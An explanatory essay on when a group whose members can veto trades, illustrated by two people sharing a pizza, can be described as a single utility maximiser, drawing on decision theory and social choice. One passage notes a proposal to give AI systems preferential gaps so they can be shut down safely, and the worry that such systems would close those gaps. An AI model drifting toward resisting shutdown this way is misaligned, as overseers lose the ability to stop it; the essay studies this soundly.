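# When a group with strongly incomplete preferences can be described as a utility maximiser

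## What does it mean for a group to have no preference between two outcomes?

In decision theory, a preference relation records which outcomes an agent prefers to which others. A utility function represents this relation by assigning a number $u(x)$ to every outcome $x$, such that the agent prefers $y$ to $x$ exactly when $u(y) > u(x)$. Economists also use utility functions for households, firms and markets, treating each group as if it were one agent. This works only if the group's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the group either prefers one of them or counts them as equally good. Many groups don't meet this condition. For example, a group that acts only when nobody objects will often do nothing, and it is hard to infer a ranking from inaction.

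Economists have studied incomplete preferences since at least the 1960s. Since 2019, a handful of AI safety researchers have debated the narrower question of whether a group with such preferences has a reason to get rid of them and become a single utility maximiser. Most of that debate relies on one small example.

### Two people and five pizzas

The example comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*. John and David have to share one pizza. An outcome is one of several mutually exclusive states the group can be in, here the state of having a particular pizza. John and David are the members, and each has a complete ranking of his own:

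| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The two of them start with a pizza. Then, say three times, somebody offers to swap their current pizza for another picked at random. Under the veto rule, they swap if both of them prefer the new pizza. Otherwise one of them vetoes the swap and they keep what they have.

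Five pizzas make ten pairs. Both members rank cheese last, which settles four pairs, and sausage first, which settles three more. The remaining three pairs are among mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the group does too. But they disagree about anchovy. John likes it less than mushroom (1 against 2) and pepperoni (1 against 3), while David likes it more than either (3 against 1 for mushroom and 2 for pepperoni). So the group has a preference on eight pairs and none on the other two.

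A trade policy is the rule that gives, for each outcome held and each outcome offered, the group's answer. An outsider who watched John and David for long enough could fill in all of it:

| Holding | Cheese offered | Mushroom offered | Pepperoni offered | Anchovy offered | Sausage offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | – | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Mushroom | refuse | – | accept | refuse (John) | accept |
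| Pepperoni | refuse | refuse | – | refuse (John) | accept |
| Anchovy | refuse | refuse (David) | refuse (David) | – | accept |
| Sausage | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | – |

The name in brackets is the member who objects when the other would have agreed. Only the order of the utilities matters here. Multiply all of John's numbers by a hundred and every entry stays the same. (The sizes start to matter once the members compare gambles.)

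The group's final pizza therefore depends on the order of the offers. Suppose John and David start with cheese and are offered mushroom, anchovy, and then pepperoni. They take the mushroom, John blocks the anchovy, and they finish with pepperoni. If they are instead offered anchovy, mushroom, and then pepperoni, they take the anchovy, David blocks the other two, and they finish with anchovy. An agent with a strict ranking of the five pizzas would end up with the same one both times.

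The group prefers pepperoni to mushroom but won't trade either of them for anchovy, or anchovy for either of them. Preferences that contain such a triple are strongly incomplete. No utility function fits them, because anchovy would need the same number as both mushroom and pepperoni, which must have different numbers.

### A gap is neither a tie nor a secret

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes two ways an agent can lack a strict preference between $X$ and $Y$. The agent is indifferent if it likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$ and $Y$ at least as much as $X$. If neither holds, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, or here just a gap. The group has a gap between mushroom and anchovy, which behaves differently from indifference.

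A lack of preference between two options can be a tie or a gap, and improving one option slightly shows which it is. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollars won't prefer either, but will prefer one if a dollar is added to it, so the original choice was a tie. In Thornley's other example, someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they might still have none when the egg comes with a dollar, the lack of preference is a gap.

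John and David pass this test for a gap, and the table gives the margins. Suppose that an offer can come with a bonus that adds the same amount to each member's utility. The group will switch from mushroom to anchovy only if the bonus exceeds 1, because John loses 1 in the switch. It will switch from anchovy to mushroom only if the bonus exceeds 2, because David loses 2. Switching from pepperoni to anchovy takes a bonus above 2 to compensate John, and switching from anchovy to pepperoni takes a bonus above 1 to compensate David. Any bonus below 1 therefore leaves both gaps in place, whichever pizza it comes with.

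Refusals alone can't distinguish indifference from a preference gap, so the test also needs a small improvement to one of the options. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth 2019), the post that began the argument, takes an indifferent agent to be one that will switch back and forth as long as switching has no downside, while an agent with a gap stays put. But if switching is even a slight bother, an indifferent agent will stay put too, and Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by letting a utility maximiser refuse both trades between two tied options. An agent that refuses both trades may therefore be indifferent, but not if it still refuses them when a small bonus is added to either option.

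In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986), the economist Truman Bewley describes an old worry that behaviour can never reveal a gap. It belongs to a view he does not share, on which choices define preferences. Suppose someone picks $x$ over $y$, and you offer a small bribe to switch. Accepting looks like indifference and refusing looks like a strict preference for $x$, so neither response reveals a gap. This seems right for a person choosing once from a menu. John and David's preferences are easier to identify because they are always holding something, so we can run the test starting from either option. They refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy plus a small bonus, and they also refuse the reverse swap with a small bonus. A strict preference could explain one of those refusals but not both.

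It may also seem that the group does rank mushroom against anchovy and the observer hasn't found out how. This is sometimes true of a person. A shopper who has never tasted anchovies may decline to swap either topping for the other, but happily swap in one direction after tasting one.

*Why Subagents?* has a construction that shows what this reading would commit one to. List the outcomes so that every preference the group has points forward along the list, and use each outcome's position as its number. Wentworth calls the result a weak utility function: where the agent has a preference, it is for the higher number, and where it has none, the numbers mean nothing. For the pizzas there are three such lists. Cheese, mushroom, pepperoni and sausage have to come in that order, and anchovy can go just above cheese, between mushroom and pepperoni, or just below sausage. Each list is a completion,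 that is, a ranking without gaps that keeps every preference the group already had. (Allowing ties adds two more, with anchovy level with mushroom or with pepperoni.)

If any of the three lists were the group's secret ranking, the group would accept ten trades, one for each pair. It accepts eight. Each list therefore predicts two trades that the group refuses, and watching for longer won't change this, because John and David will keep refusing them. Wentworth objects that weak utility functions treat a preference for staying where one is as if it were an unknown. In the pizza case, the list with anchovy near the bottom is John's own ranking, the list with anchovy near the top is David's, and the list with anchovy in the middle belongs to neither of them.

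### Two readings of the veto rule, and what Bewley adds

"Nobody objects" can mean that every member gains or only that no member loses. Wentworth and Lorell use the first meaning in the pizza game, where both members must prefer the new pizza. *Why Subagents?* uses the second, so a member approves any change that does not lower that member's utility. Economists usually add that at least one member must gain, which rules out swaps that benefit nobody, and call such a change a Pareto improvement.

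The two readings agree on the five pizzas because neither John nor David ranks any of them equally. They disagree if we add an olive pizza worth 2 to John and 2 to David. John is then indifferent between olive and mushroom, and David is indifferent between olive and pepperoni. If every member must gain, the group won't go from mushroom to olive, because John gains nothing, or from olive to pepperoni, because David gains nothing. It will still go straight from mushroom to pepperoni, so the three pizzas form another strongly incomplete triple. If it is enough that nobody loses and somebody gains, the group makes both trades and ranks pepperoni above olive and olive above mushroom. The stricter reading can therefore produce strong incompleteness just because one member is indifferent to each trade. Anchovy's gaps remain under either reading, because somebody would lose from each of those trades.

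The veto rule determines what the group prefers, and also that it does nothing when it has no preference. Bewley treated these two things separately. He considered a single person who doesn't know the probabilities of events, and dropped the assumption that this person can compare any two gambles. Given the other standard axioms, the person has a set of probability distributions and prefers one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. Each distribution is like a member of a group with a veto. The distributions represent different beliefs, whereas John and David have different tastes, but both cases require unanimity.

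A ticket pays one unit of utility if it rains, and a person's probabilities for rain run from 0.3 to 0.5. This person will buy the ticket for less than 0.3 and sell it for more than 0.5. At a price of 0.4, the person prefers neither the ticket nor the money, and the theory so far doesn't determine what they will do. Bewley adds what he calls the inertia assumption, which says that there is a status quo and the person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. So at 0.4, the person keeps whichever of the two they already have.

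Bewley says inertia is consistent with rationality but doesn't follow from it. He needs this extra assumption to rule out money pumps, which are sequences of offers that lead an agent to an outcome worse by its own preferences than one it could have had. If people chose arbitrarily whenever they had a gap, they could swap $A$ for $B$ minus a little money, then $B$ for $C$, then $C$ for $A$, and end up with $A$ and less money. With inertia, each swap has to be an improvement, so this can't happen.

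Bewley's account differs from the pizza game in one respect that matters. In his main version, the status quo is whatever the person was planning to do, and inertia applies to surprises, meaning alternatives to which the person had given probability zero. When people foresee the alternatives, they pick a whole plan that no other plan beats, and single steps within it need not each be an improvement. (He has another version for foreseen alternatives, which requires the new choices to be independent of the old ones.) John and David know that offers are coming but still judge each one on its own against the pizza in front of them, so their inertia is stricter than the kind Bewley defends for surprises.

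### Any consistent preferences fit some committee

The argument so far started with a group's members and derived the gaps in its preferences from them. *Why Subagents?* works in the opposite direction, starting with a system that has gaps in its preferences and unknown internals, and asking whether some committee with vetoes would behave the same way. Wentworth answers that such a committee always exists if there are finitely many outcomes and the preferences contain no cycles.

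A system with preference gaps accepts the same trades as a committee whose members each rank all the outcomes and can veto any trade. To build the committee, we take a gap between $x$ and $y$ and add a made-up preference for $y$ over $x$. This can't create a cycle, because a cycle would need a chain of existing preferences leading from $y$ up to $x$, and then the system would already have preferred $x$ to $y$. We can therefore sort the outcomes into a list that respects the existing preferences and the added one, and this list becomes one member's ranking. Adding the opposite preference instead gives a second member, and we repeat this for every gap. All the members share the system's actual preferences, so they approve the trades it prefers. Across each gap, at least two members disagree, so one of them vetoes a trade in either direction.

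Mathematicians proved the general result long before. *Intersection Quasi-Orderings* (Bossert, 1999) summarises the history. Szpilrajn showed in 1930 that every partial order extends to a complete ranking. Dushnik and Miller showed in 1941 that every partial order consists of exactly the comparisons that some collection of complete rankings agree on, and Donaldson and Weymark extended this to preferences with ties in 1998. These results also hold for infinite sets of outcomes, though an infinite set may require a group with infinitely many members.

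Wentworth counts a system as preferring $B$ to $A$ whenever a path of preferences leads from $A$ up to $B$, which makes the preferences transitive by definition. But a system could trade $A$ for $B$ and $B$ for $C$ while refusing to trade $A$ for $C$ directly. This system has no cycle, but no committee behaves like it, because members who all prefer $B$ to $A$ and $C$ to $B$ also all prefer $C$ to $A$. So if the result is read as a claim about trade policies, it needs transitivity as well as the absence of cycles.

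The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of members, each with a complete ranking, whose agreement reproduces those preferences. For the pizzas, the construction above could use up to four members, two for each gap, but John and David are enough. One member wouldn't be enough, because a single ranking has no gaps, so the order dimension is 2. If we plot each pizza with John's utility on the horizontal axis and David's on the vertical axis, the group prefers one pizza to another exactly when it lies both further right and higher. Anchovy is higher than mushroom and pepperoni but further left, so it has a gap with each.

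The example's small size helps, because two members always suffice when there are at most five outcomes, according to *A characterization of two-agent Pareto representable orderings*, but may not when there are six or more. Suppose the toppings are onion, olive and pepper, and the outcomes are the three pizzas with one topping and the three with two. The group prefers a two-topping pizza to either of the single-topping pizzas whose topping it includes, and has a gap between every other pair. To reproduce the gap between onion alone and olive-with-pepper, some member must rank onion alone above olive-with-pepper. Likewise, some member must rank olive alone above onion-with-pepper. No member can do both, because their ranking would be circular: onion alone above olive-with-pepper, above olive alone, above onion-with-pepper, above onion alone. The same holds for any two toppings, so the group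 needs three members, one for each topping. For finite sets of outcomes, Qi (2015), in *Paretian partial orders*, gives two independent conditions that identify when two members are enough.

All of this concerns outcomes that are certain. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) describes a parallel result for gambles, going back to Aumann, that a set of expected utility functions can represent incomplete preferences over lotteries. In theory, then, the system can be described as having members with the cardinal utilities that bargaining over probabilities requires. But those utilities come from the system's preferences over gambles, which a table of pizza swaps doesn't contain.

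The committee theorem is about behaviour. Suppose the pizza group had a third member whose ranking, from the bottom, is cheese, mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni, sausage. The trade policy would stay the same, because this member agrees with everything that John and David agree on. So we cannot tell from the policy how many members there are, or whether there are any. A single agent may have gaps in its preferences because it lacks information or ran out of time to compare the options, and under the theorem its behaviour would still match that of a fictitious committee. Real members could talk, strike deals and compensate each other, but we would need a further argument to conclude the same of fictitious ones. Wentworth treats the question of whether the committee physically exists as a separate, empirical one. He conjectures that human behaviour approximates the choices of such a committee, and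 suggests that one could in principle check by scanning a whole brain and looking for either one optimiser or several that negotiate.

### The dispute

In 2019 Wentworth thought that committees like this were stable. *Why Subagents?* presents them as an alternative to the utility maximiser: nobody can run a money pump on them, because every trade they accept leaves no member worse off, so nothing pushes them to change. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise. Soares argued that the members would notice that their vetoes leave them worse off than they could be. Before any offers arrived, they would sign contracts giving up some of those vetoes, until the group behaved like a single utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell wrote this argument up in June 2023, in a post that opens by quoting the 2019 claim and retracting it. They returned to the subject because Thornley had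 proposed using gaps to build AI systems that people can safely shut down, and that proposal may fail if systems with gaps tend to close them.

Thornley denies that gaps are a defect. In *There are no coherence theorems*, published four months before the retraction, he argues that an agent can keep its gaps and still avoid every money pump for completeness if it never chooses something it likes less than an option it turned down earlier. The two arguments address somewhat different questions. Thornley's agent knows in advance which trades it will face, and he asks whether it ends up with less than it could have had. John and David face random offers, and Wentworth and Lorell ask whether a contract would improve their chances before the first offer comes.

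## Which group preferences can a single utility function describe?

Wentworth and Lorell argue that members of a group with strongly incomplete preferences can gain by giving up some of their vetoes, and that any other group is already a utility maximiser. How much the members can gain depends on which trades they expect and what they can agree to. The second claim is purely mathematical and holds if the group's preferences are transitive.

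### Turning gaps into ties

The notation $y \succ x$ means that the group prefers $y$ to $x$. In a strongly incomplete triple, $B \succ A$, but the group has a gap between $C$ and each of the other two options. As with the pizzas, a utility function would have to treat both gaps as ties, which would give $A$ and $B$ equal utility even though $B \succ A$.

Preferences are weakly incomplete if they have gaps but no such triple. The group's preferences become weakly incomplete if a third person, Maria, joins John and David. Her ranking, from worst to best, is cheese, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, sausage. All three people rank cheese last and sausage first. But Maria prefers mushroom to pepperoni, so the group loses its only preference among the three middle pizzas and never swaps one of them for another. The utilities 0 for cheese, 1 for each middle pizza and 2 for sausage now predict every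 trade the group accepts, although no utility function could do this for John and David alone.

A single utility function can also describe any preferences that aren't strongly incomplete. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, the group never prefers both $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$, and its preferences are transitive: if $z \succ y$ and $y \succ x$, then $z \succ x$. If there is also no strongly incomplete triple, we can build the utility function in four steps.

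1. Put two outcomes in the same tie class if the group has no preference between them. These classes never overlap. If the group has no preference between $x$ and $y$ and none between $y$ and $z$, it can't have one between $x$ and $z$ either, because the three would then form a strongly incomplete triple.
2. Take two outcomes from different classes. The group must prefer one of them, since otherwise they would be in the same class.
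3. All the preferences between two classes point the same way. Suppose $x$ and $x'$ are in one class, $y$ is in another, and $x \succ y$. If $y \succ x'$, then transitivity gives $x \succ x'$, but the group has no preference between members of a class. So $x' \succ y$. The same reasoning works if we replace $y$ by another member of its class.
4. The classes therefore form a ranking, and transitivity keeps it from going round in a circle. Number the classes from the bottom and give each outcome the number of its class.

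Wentworth and Lorell prove this in much the same way, by merging sets of outcomes until no more can be merged. Their stated consistency condition, that preferences contain no cycles, is slightly too weak for step 3. A group might prefer pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy but have no preference between pepperoni and anchovy. These preferences contain no cycle, and because they have only one gap, they contain no strongly incomplete triple either. But a utility function would have to put pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy while giving pepperoni and anchovy equal utility, which is impossible. Wentworth's 2019 practice of counting any chain of preferred trades as a preference fixes this by making preferences transitive.

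Only step 4 needs the number of outcomes to be finite, because infinitely many classes may have no lowest one to start from. The economist Peter Fishburn proved that a utility function still exists if we can put the classes in a numbered list, as Droganova and Iliev (2013) recount in *On the Preference Relations with Negatively Transitive Asymmetric Part. I*. We can construct one by listing the classes in any order, giving the $i$th class a weight of $1/2^i$, and letting an outcome's utility be the total weight of the classes below it.

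With more classes than that, even complete preferences can lack a utility function. Suppose a group ranks pizzas by diameter and uses thickness only to break ties, where both can be any real number in some range. A utility function would have to give each diameter its own stretch of the number line, with room for thin and thick pizzas of that size. These stretches couldn't overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But there are more diameters than fractions, so no such function exists.

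### The textbook condition

Economists usually state the requirement for a utility function in another form, called negative transitivity. A strict preference is negatively transitive if, whenever $y \succ x$, every third outcome $z$ satisfies $y \succ z$ or $z \succ x$. The pizza preference fails this test because pepperoni beats mushroom, but anchovy neither loses to pepperoni nor beats mushroom.

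For preferences that never point both ways, negative transitivity is equivalent to transitivity plus the absence of strongly incomplete triples. It rules out these triples because it requires $B \succ C$ or $C \succ A$. It also implies transitivity. If $z \succ y$ and $y \succ x$, applying negative transitivity to $z \succ y$ with $x$ as the third outcome gives $z \succ x$ or $x \succ y$. Since $y \succ x$ excludes $x \succ y$, we have $z \succ x$.

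Conversely, suppose that preferences are transitive and have no strongly incomplete triple, and that $y \succ x$. Any third outcome $z$ must be comparable to at least one of $x$ and $y$. If $y \succ z$ or $z \succ x$, the condition holds. If $z \succ y$, then $z \succ x$ by transitivity, and if $x \succ z$, then $y \succ z$. The condition holds in every case, so Wentworth and Lorell's distinction between strong and weak incompleteness matches one that economists drew decades earlier.

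Droganova and Iliev also describe what a utility function leaves out. They start from an ordinary ranking and replace each position with what they call a balloon, a set of outcomes sorted into groups. Outcomes in the same group are tied, and outcomes in different groups of the same balloon have gaps between them. They show that every preference relation whose strict part is negatively transitive arises this way. The utility function records only which balloon an outcome is in. John, David and Maria's three middle pizzas are in the same balloon, so they all get utility 1 whether the group likes them equally or can't agree about them.

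### Small improvements make a triple

Philosophers call the reasoning behind the small-bonus test for gaps the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz used it in the 1980s as a mark of incommensurable options, and Ruth Chang later used it to argue that two options can be "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Both uses have the same structure as the pizza example. Let $x^+$ be a slightly improved $x$. Someone who prefers $x^+$ to $x$ but has a gap between $y$ and each of them has a strongly incomplete triple.

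Gaps like these stop being weak and harmless if someone offers a slightly improved version of one option and the gap remains. The agent is then missing more than a tie-breaker between things it values almost equally. Suppose John, David and Maria can also get a mushroom pizza with a voucher that each of them likes a little. All three prefer it to plain mushroom. But if the voucher is small enough, David still prefers anchovy to both mushroom options, while John still prefers both to anchovy. The group now has a strongly incomplete triple, and the utilities 0, 1 and 2 no longer work. Its incompleteness was weak only because the list of outcomes was short. Any gap that remains after a small improvement to one option becomes strong once the improved option is added to the list. The gaps that Thornley wants to build into AI systems are of this sort, so Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies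 to them.

We can also distinguish indifference from indecision without adding bonuses. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices can reveal indecision, although economists have commonly held that the preferences revealed by someone's choices must be complete. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, explain that the test is whether the two options compare in the same way with everything else. A person who is indifferent between $x$ and $y$ should prefer $x$ to $z$ exactly when they prefer $y$ to $z$, and should prefer $z$ to $x$ exactly when they prefer $z$ to $y$. If this fails for some $z$, the person is undecided between $x$ and $y$.

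When preferences are transitive, this test picks out exactly the gaps that belong to a strongly incomplete triple. Suppose a person has no preference between $x$ and $y$, but $x \succ z$ and not $y \succ z$. Then $z \succ y$ is impossible, because transitivity would give $x \succ y$. So the person has no preference between $y$ and $z$ either, and the three outcomes form a strongly incomplete triple, with $y$ as the one that compares with neither of the others. The case where $z$ is preferred to only one of $x$ and $y$ is a mirror image. For John and David, pepperoni is $z$. The group prefers pepperoni to mushroom but not to anchovy, so it can't be indifferent between mushroom and anchovy.

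By the same reasoning, Eliaz and Ok's test classifies every weakly incomplete gap as a tie. This is partly a decision about labels. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that treating such pairs as ties does not further restrict the choices the theory can explain. No choice from the existing menus could show that the label is wrong, but a choice involving a new option, such as the voucher, could.

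The difference also appears in choices from menus. Suppose a single person has John and David's preferences and accepts any item that nothing else on the menu beats. This person would accept either item from a menu of mushroom and anchovy, but only anchovy or pepperoni if pepperoni were added. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, the usual test of whether choices fit a utility function. Since mushroom is acceptable when anchovy is available, the axiom requires mushroom to be acceptable from any menu that contains both and from which anchovy is acceptable. Eliaz and Ok use a weaker axiom, which requires mushroom to be acceptable from a menu only if, for each of that menu's acceptable items, mushroom is acceptable from some menu containing that item. Mushroom is never acceptable when pepperoni is available, so the person's choices satisfy the weaker axiom.

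Ok and Tserenjigmid give a version for someone whose choices vary from day to day, who picks $x$ over $y$ half the time and $x$ over $z$ half the time, but always picks $y$ over $z$. A complete ranking with random choices between tied options can't explain this, because $x$ would have to tie with both $y$ and $z$, which would make $y$ and $z$ tie as well. The pattern is the same as in the pizza example, with $x$ as anchovy, $y$ as pepperoni and $z$ as mushroom.

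*Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (Mandler 2009) uses sequences of trades instead. An agent can swap indifferent options as often as it likes without ending up with something inferior, but swaps across gaps can leave it worse off. If John and David agreed to every swap on which they had no preference as a group, they could trade pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, and end up with a pizza they both like less than the one they started with. *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (Mandler 2025) defines two options as indifferent when they have the same better options and the same worse options, and finds this equivalent to testing whether swapping them can make a harmless sequence of trades harmful.

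Whether real people's preferences fall into tie classes is an empirical question. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, had 138 people choose from 50 menus drawn from six pairs of gift cards, and let them choose more than one pair from a menu. One randomly selected menu determined each person's reward. People who had chosen every pair on it received one at random. Those who had chosen only some of the pairs then picked their reward from the menu, and received less cash if they picked a pair they hadn't chosen before.

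For each of 138 people, Gerasimou counted how many of their 50 choices he had to discard before the rest fitted a utility function, with or without ties. He had to discard 15 or fewer for 100 of the people, but at least 25 for every one of 10,000 simulated random choosers. Of those 100 people, 83% had at least one tie in their best-fitting ranking. So utility functions with ties describe most of these people fairly well, although 15 discards out of 50 is a generous allowance. The experiment is less informative about gaps, because someone who couldn't compare two pairs of gift cards might also have chosen both, which the analysis would have counted as a tie.

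### Complete preferences can still go in circles

The proof assumed transitivity, and completeness doesn't supply it. Suppose John, David and Maria stop giving everyone a veto and let the majority decide:

| Pair | John | David | Maria | Majority rule | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni or mushroom | pepperoni | pepperoni | mushroom | pepperoni | no preference |
| Mushroom or anchovy | mushroom | anchovy | mushroom | mushroom | no preference |
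| Anchovy or pepperoni | pepperoni | anchovy | anchovy | anchovy | no preference |

Majority rule ranks every pair, so the group's preferences are not strongly incomplete. But they form a cycle, because pepperoni beats mushroom, mushroom beats anchovy, and anchovy beats pepperoni. A group holding mushroom would swap it for pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom again, with two of the three members in favour each time. If each swap cost a few pence and the majority still thought it worth paying, the group would end up with its original pizza and less money.

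The veto rule, which requires unanimity, can't produce a cycle in which the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because every swap has to raise each member's utility. However, it often leaves some pairs of options unranked. Majority rule always ranks every pair when the number of voters is odd and there are no ties, but it sometimes produces cycles.

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem limits the rules a group can use to combine its members' rankings when there are at least three outcomes. Suppose a rule produces a complete and transitive group ranking whatever rankings the members have. Suppose also that it follows the members when they all agree, and that it ranks each pair of outcomes using only the members' rankings of that pair, a condition called independence. Then one member is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

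John Weymark showed in 1984 that if we drop completeness but keep Arrow's other conditions, the rule must give power to an oligarchy. This is a set of members who get their way whenever they all agree, and who can each veto any group preference that goes against their own. A dictator is an oligarchy with one member. If the rule must also treat all members alike, the oligarchy has to include everyone. If, in addition, no member ranks two options as tied, the only possible rule is the veto rule.

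John and David's rule is therefore less arbitrary than it looks, and any contract that completes their preferences must violate one of these conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's proposed contract violates independence. John agrees to let the group trade mushroom for anchovy because he expects to gain when David lets it trade anchovy for pepperoni, so the group's ranking of one pair depends on the members' preferences over another.

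### How common is the triple?

John and David are the two members of a group, and each ranks the outcomes from worst to best without ties. The group has a utility function exactly when we can get David's ranking by cutting John's into consecutive blocks and reversing the order inside each block. Outcomes in the same block have equal utility for the group. The two members disagree about every pair within a block, so David's order there is the reverse of John's. They agree about every pair of outcomes from different blocks, so the blocks stay in the same order.

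A line of $n$ outcomes has $n-1$ gaps, and we can either cut or not cut at each one. So $2^{n-1}$ of David's $n!$ possible orders avoid strong incompleteness.

| Outcomes | David's orders that allow a utility function | All of David's orders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 33% |
| 5 | 16 | 120 | 13% |
| 10 | 512 | 3,628,800 | 0.014% |

For the three middle pizzas, John's order is anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni. The two orders that fail are David's (mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy) and Maria's (pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom). Any two of the three friends have strongly incomplete preferences as a pair, but all three together do not.

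These figures are based on every order being equally likely, but real people who share a pizza probably agree more than that. David's order still fails if he moves just one outcome past two others and leaves the rest where John had them. So a pair of members who mostly agree will still fail unless their disagreements have the right pattern.

Adding members at random can make strong incompleteness less likely. With three outcomes, the chance of it is a third for groups of two or three members, 23% for four and 14% for five. Disappointingly, it falls because larger groups are more likely to disagree about every pair of outcomes, and a group that agrees on nothing has a utility function that gives every outcome the same number.

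### One-way functions

If no utility function fits, we can use one of Wentworth's weak utility functions, or one-way functions. These match every preference the group has, but they also predict trades across gaps that the group refuses to make.

A one-way function is still useful for choosing from a menu. If we pick the item with the highest number, the group won't prefer anything else on the menu to it. Of the three middle pizzas, John ranks pepperoni highest and David ranks anchovy highest, and both are reasonable choices for the group. Neither ranks mushroom highest. But John and David hold one pizza and consider one offer, and their answer depends on which pizza they hold. A function that ranks anchovy above or below pepperoni favours the same pizza whichever one the group is holding.

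We also learn little about a group from its one-way functions. John's utility function is a one-way function for every group that includes him and requires unanimity, whether the other members are David alone or David and Maria. If the members of a group agree on nothing, every function is a one-way function for it.

### A utility function with a threshold

Another option is to keep a single number for each outcome but require a minimum gain before the group will trade. For John and David, these numbers work:

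| Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.65 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

The group accepts a trade if the number rises by more than 1, and otherwise refuses. Going from mushroom to pepperoni gains 1.1, so the group accepts. Going from mushroom to anchovy, or from anchovy to pepperoni, gains 0.55, so it refuses. Every other upward step gains at least 1.1. The function therefore matches the group's preferences on all ten pairs, including the two gaps that no utility function could represent without the threshold.

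Preferences that fit a description like this are called semiorders. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced them to model people who can't notice small differences. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), he objected to the standard assumption that indifference is transitive. In his best-known example, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. We prepare 401 cups, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and has no preference between them, but prefers the first cup to the last. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) gives the modern definition: $y$ is preferred to $x$ exactly when $u(y) - u(x) > 1$, where the choice of 1 is only a matter of scale.

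The numbers in such a function are not very informative. If the other four pizzas keep their numbers, anchovy can have any number from 1.2 to 2.1 without changing any trade. Its number could be close to mushroom's or to pepperoni's.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes showed in 1958 that transitive preferences over finitely many outcomes have a threshold description exactly when they avoid two patterns.

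- **A chain of three with an outsider.** The group prefers $z$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$, and has a gap between $w$ and each of them. The two preferences put $z$ more than 2 above $x$. But $w$ has to be within 1 of both, so they can be at most 2 apart.
- **Two separate chains of two.** The group prefers $y$ to $x$ and $w$ to $v$, with a gap between every outcome in one pair and every outcome in the other. The preferences make $u(y) + u(w)$ exceed $u(x) + u(v)$ by more than 2. The gaps allow $y$ to be at most 1 above $v$, and $w$ at most 1 above $x$, so the excess can't be more than 2.

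With four outcomes and two members, these patterns exclude 3 of the 24 orders David might have. A fixed threshold can describe the group's preferences for the other 21, while an ordinary utility function can do so for only 8. Because the pizza example is so small, it overstates how well the threshold works.

Suppose John and David are also offered a mushroom pizza with a bonus that adds half a unit to each member's utility, making it worth 2.5 to John and 1.5 to David. Both prefer it to plain mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni to it, so the three options form a chain. David prefers anchovy to all three, while John prefers all three to anchovy, so the group has no preference between anchovy and any of them. A utility function with a fixed threshold can no longer describe the group's preferences.

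Luce's coffee drinker and the pizza group lack a utility function for different reasons. The coffee drinker ignores all small differences, and an agent with a fixed threshold of this kind turns down any bonus smaller than the threshold. John and David don't ignore small differences they agree about, so they accept an offer of the pizza they already hold plus a tiny bonus that both of them like.

*Double Threshold Digraphs* loosens the model by adding a second threshold. A preference requires a utility difference above $t_1$ and is guaranteed by one above $t_2$, while in between the group may or may not have a preference. But suppose every outcome in a chain of $k$ outcomes has a gap with anchovy. The top and bottom of the chain differ by more than $(k-1)t_1$, and by at most $2t_2$, because each is within $t_2$ of anchovy. If bonuses come in tenths of a unit, the chain from mushroom to pepperoni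 has eleven outcomes, so $t_2$ must be more than five times $t_1$. Finer bonuses raise the ratio of $t_2$ to $t_1$ without limit, and the model then fits only because it makes hardly any predictions.

### Is a small bid–ask spread harmless?

Wentworth and Lorell use a threshold to defend letting a utility maximiser refuse both trades between tied outcomes, where the usual definition has it accept both. They say the difference doesn't matter in practice, because we can assume that the agent has a small bid–ask spread, so that it takes some positive incentive to make it trade. (In a market, the bid–ask spread is the difference between the price at which a dealer buys and the higher price at which the dealer sells.)

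With finitely many outcomes, this is right as long as the spread is smaller than the smallest difference between two tie classes. The agent then refuses trades between tied outcomes and accepts every trade to a better class. How small the spread must be depends on the outcomes. John and David's original five pizzas fit a utility function with a spread of 1, which is large enough to create the strongly incomplete triple.

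When outcomes include amounts of money, an agent can have strongly incomplete preferences by Wentworth and Lorell's definition however small its spread is. Suppose an agent wants only money and trades only for a gain of more than its spread, $s$. It won't swap nothing for $0.6s$, or $0.6s$ for $1.2s$, but it will swap nothing for $1.2s$.

Such an agent still finishes within $s$ of the best offer it received, because its holdings never get worse and it only turns down offers worth at most $s$ more than what it holds. If $s$ is a penny, it ends up at most a penny worse off than an agent that takes every improvement. In this sense, Wentworth and Lorell are right that a small spread is harmless, even though it makes the preferences strongly incomplete.

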